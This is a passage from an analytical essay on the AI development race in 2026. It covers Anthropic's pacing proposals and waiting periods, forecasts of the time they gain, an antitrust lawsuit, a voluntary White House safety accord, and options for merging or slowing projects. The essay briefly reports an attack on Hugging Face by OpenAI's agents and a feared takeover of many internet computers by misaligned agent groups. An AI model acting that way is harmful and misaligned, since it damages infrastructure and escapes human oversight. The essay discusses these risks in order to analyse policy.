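This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is a claim by a chief executive with an interest in the conclusion. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He argues that this is a bad trade if even the best practices are far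 from good enough. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired.

Forethought found it unclear whether the good or the bad effects of competition would be stronger. One piece of evidence for the bad effects is a statement that senior employees of several leading companies signed in July 2026. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

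### What one company did alone

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed regulating AI models somewhat like airplanes. Outside experts would test the most powerful models, and the government could block any that posed unacceptable risks. He was not asking for slower progress at that point.

By September, Amodei was asking for both. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over huge numbers of computers across the internet. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

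His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. It could do this alone because giving evaluators this access doesn't put a company behind its rivals.

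*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of November, Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next generation of models by at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and it was moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

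Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period for every new model that advances the frontier. Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer one, which would start at 60 to 90 days and could be extended by a government agency.

A waiting period doesn't stop research. It forces a company to continue with its older models for a while. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time this would gain:

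| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60–90 days of waiting after every improvement, from January 2027 | 2 months until AI can do all AI research, and 3.5–5 months until it can do nearly all office work |
| 14 days of waiting throughout the period of fastest progress | 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| A single six-week delay of the main training run | 2–3 days until AI has dangerous capabilities |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. The six-week delay gains much less time than the waiting period would, even though it sounds like the larger sacrifice, because research continues during the delay.

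The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour. Even with the six further generations of models he assumes, 14 days for each would total only 12 weeks.

Anthropic's actions are evidence that a company in a close race can voluntarily give up some speed. They are also what one would expect if competition limits how much speed a company can give up. The longest wait Anthropic accepted on its own is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it thinks the law should require of everyone.

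Anthropic's lobbying also gives some reason for caution. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticized a draft law that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers and that leaked in October. He found the draft much weaker than a rival bill in Congress, and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder. In his November essay, Amodei goes further than the draft, asking for mandatory tests and a power to block internal models too.

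### Trying to slow down together

If every company delays by the same amount, none of them loses its place. In the example with two teams, an agreement to keep full safety would raise each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5. But the agreement would be fragile, because a team that secretly lowered its safety level to 82% would raise its own payoff to 0.54 and reduce the other's to 0.34. The companies therefore need a way to check on each other, and they also need permission to make an agreement.

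It is unclear whether US antitrust law allows AI developers to agree to slow down. On September 12, the day Amodei published his first essay on pacing, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies. They argue that rivals violate antitrust law when they agree to improve their products more slowly, because subscribers get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

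The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). So they would allow a slowdown that puts one company at a competitive disadvantage, or one that requires government action, but not one that the companies agree on privately. The suit contains only allegations, and public statements of support are much less than a binding agreement, but the suit may still discourage companies from making one. Amodei had foreseen the problem and written that it would help if the government mediated such talks, or at least made them possible.

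The government did bring the companies together later that month, for a different purpose. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on safety controls, audits and supervision by their boards. Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centers and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

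The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now promised to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review its compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

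Six competitors accepted the same obligations at the same time, which is more than one would expect from the race model. But none of these obligations limits how fast a company may improve its models, so they put a company at little disadvantage in the race. The accord is better evidence that near-equal companies can accept common inspection than that they can accept a common speed limit. Inspection could make a speed limit possible later, if the auditors learn enough to notice when a company breaks it.

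### Merging projects, keeping many or slowing them all

Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge because, in their model, a team without rivals has no reason to cut corners. The recommendation also appeals to people who expect one project to pull ahead anyway and want it to be careful.

Forethought examined what would happen if the United States and its allies combined their projects into one:

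| | What a merger could improve | What could work against it |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western companies | The project would have no Western rival | Teams inside it could still compete, and regulation might have slowed separate companies too |
| Racing with China | Pooled chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to slow down later | China might pool its own projects, and a huge project could be bureaucratic and less inventive |
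| Security | There would be fewer systems to protect, and more government help | Thieves would try harder and sooner, and a very large project has many employees and buildings to protect |
| Concentration of power | Little | No competitor could expose wrongdoing, other people would have worse access to AI, and the project would be closer to the government |

Forethought's best guess was that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. A small group inside the project could secretly make its AI loyal to themselves, and few outsiders would have the expertise to find out. The project could have rules against this, but abandoning rules is easier than getting rid of competitors. Forethought was very unsure of its verdict, and its firmest conclusion was that nobody should be confident that a merger would be good.

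The verdict depends on two assumptions. First, Forethought put the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which other people dispute. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for less racing, provided the merged project used the reduced pressure to be careful. Second, Forethought considered it quite feasible to regulate the harmful effects of racing. That assumption looks weaker two years later, because the American companies have made only voluntary promises and no joint promise about speed.

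Keeping many projects preserves mutual scrutiny and makes it harder for any group to seize power, but it does not by itself ease the pressure to race. Forethought suggested ways to reduce the prize for winning. The leader could be required to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. Either rule would limit how far ahead the leader could get. Patel's proposal for public release has a similar purpose, but the race model suggests that rivals who know exactly how close they are may take more risks.

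Slowing every project reduces the pressure without choosing a winner, and it can be done with one project or several. Amodei hopes a slowdown would gain a year or two, but Chinese models were only about seven months behind American ones on average up to late 2025, so a slowdown limited to American companies could use up their lead before gaining that much time. This comparison is a little too pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would probably slow down somewhat too. Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's access to chips. But he rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In the race model, this counts as high enmity, which makes teams cut corners.

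Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. His proposal has the strongest case if alignment is as hard as he believes, and it requires the most from governments.

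Of the three policies, a common slowdown among separate companies seems the best first step. It keeps the benefits of having several developers, and governments can end it if it proves unnecessary, whereas splitting up a merged project with close ties to the state could be very hard. But it depends most on verification, because a company that secretly used a new model for research would gain on everyone who waited. Outside evaluators might detect this in American companies that let them in, but nobody has a comparable arrangement with Chinese developers. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would not provide inspectors who could check how fast the other side is developing AI.
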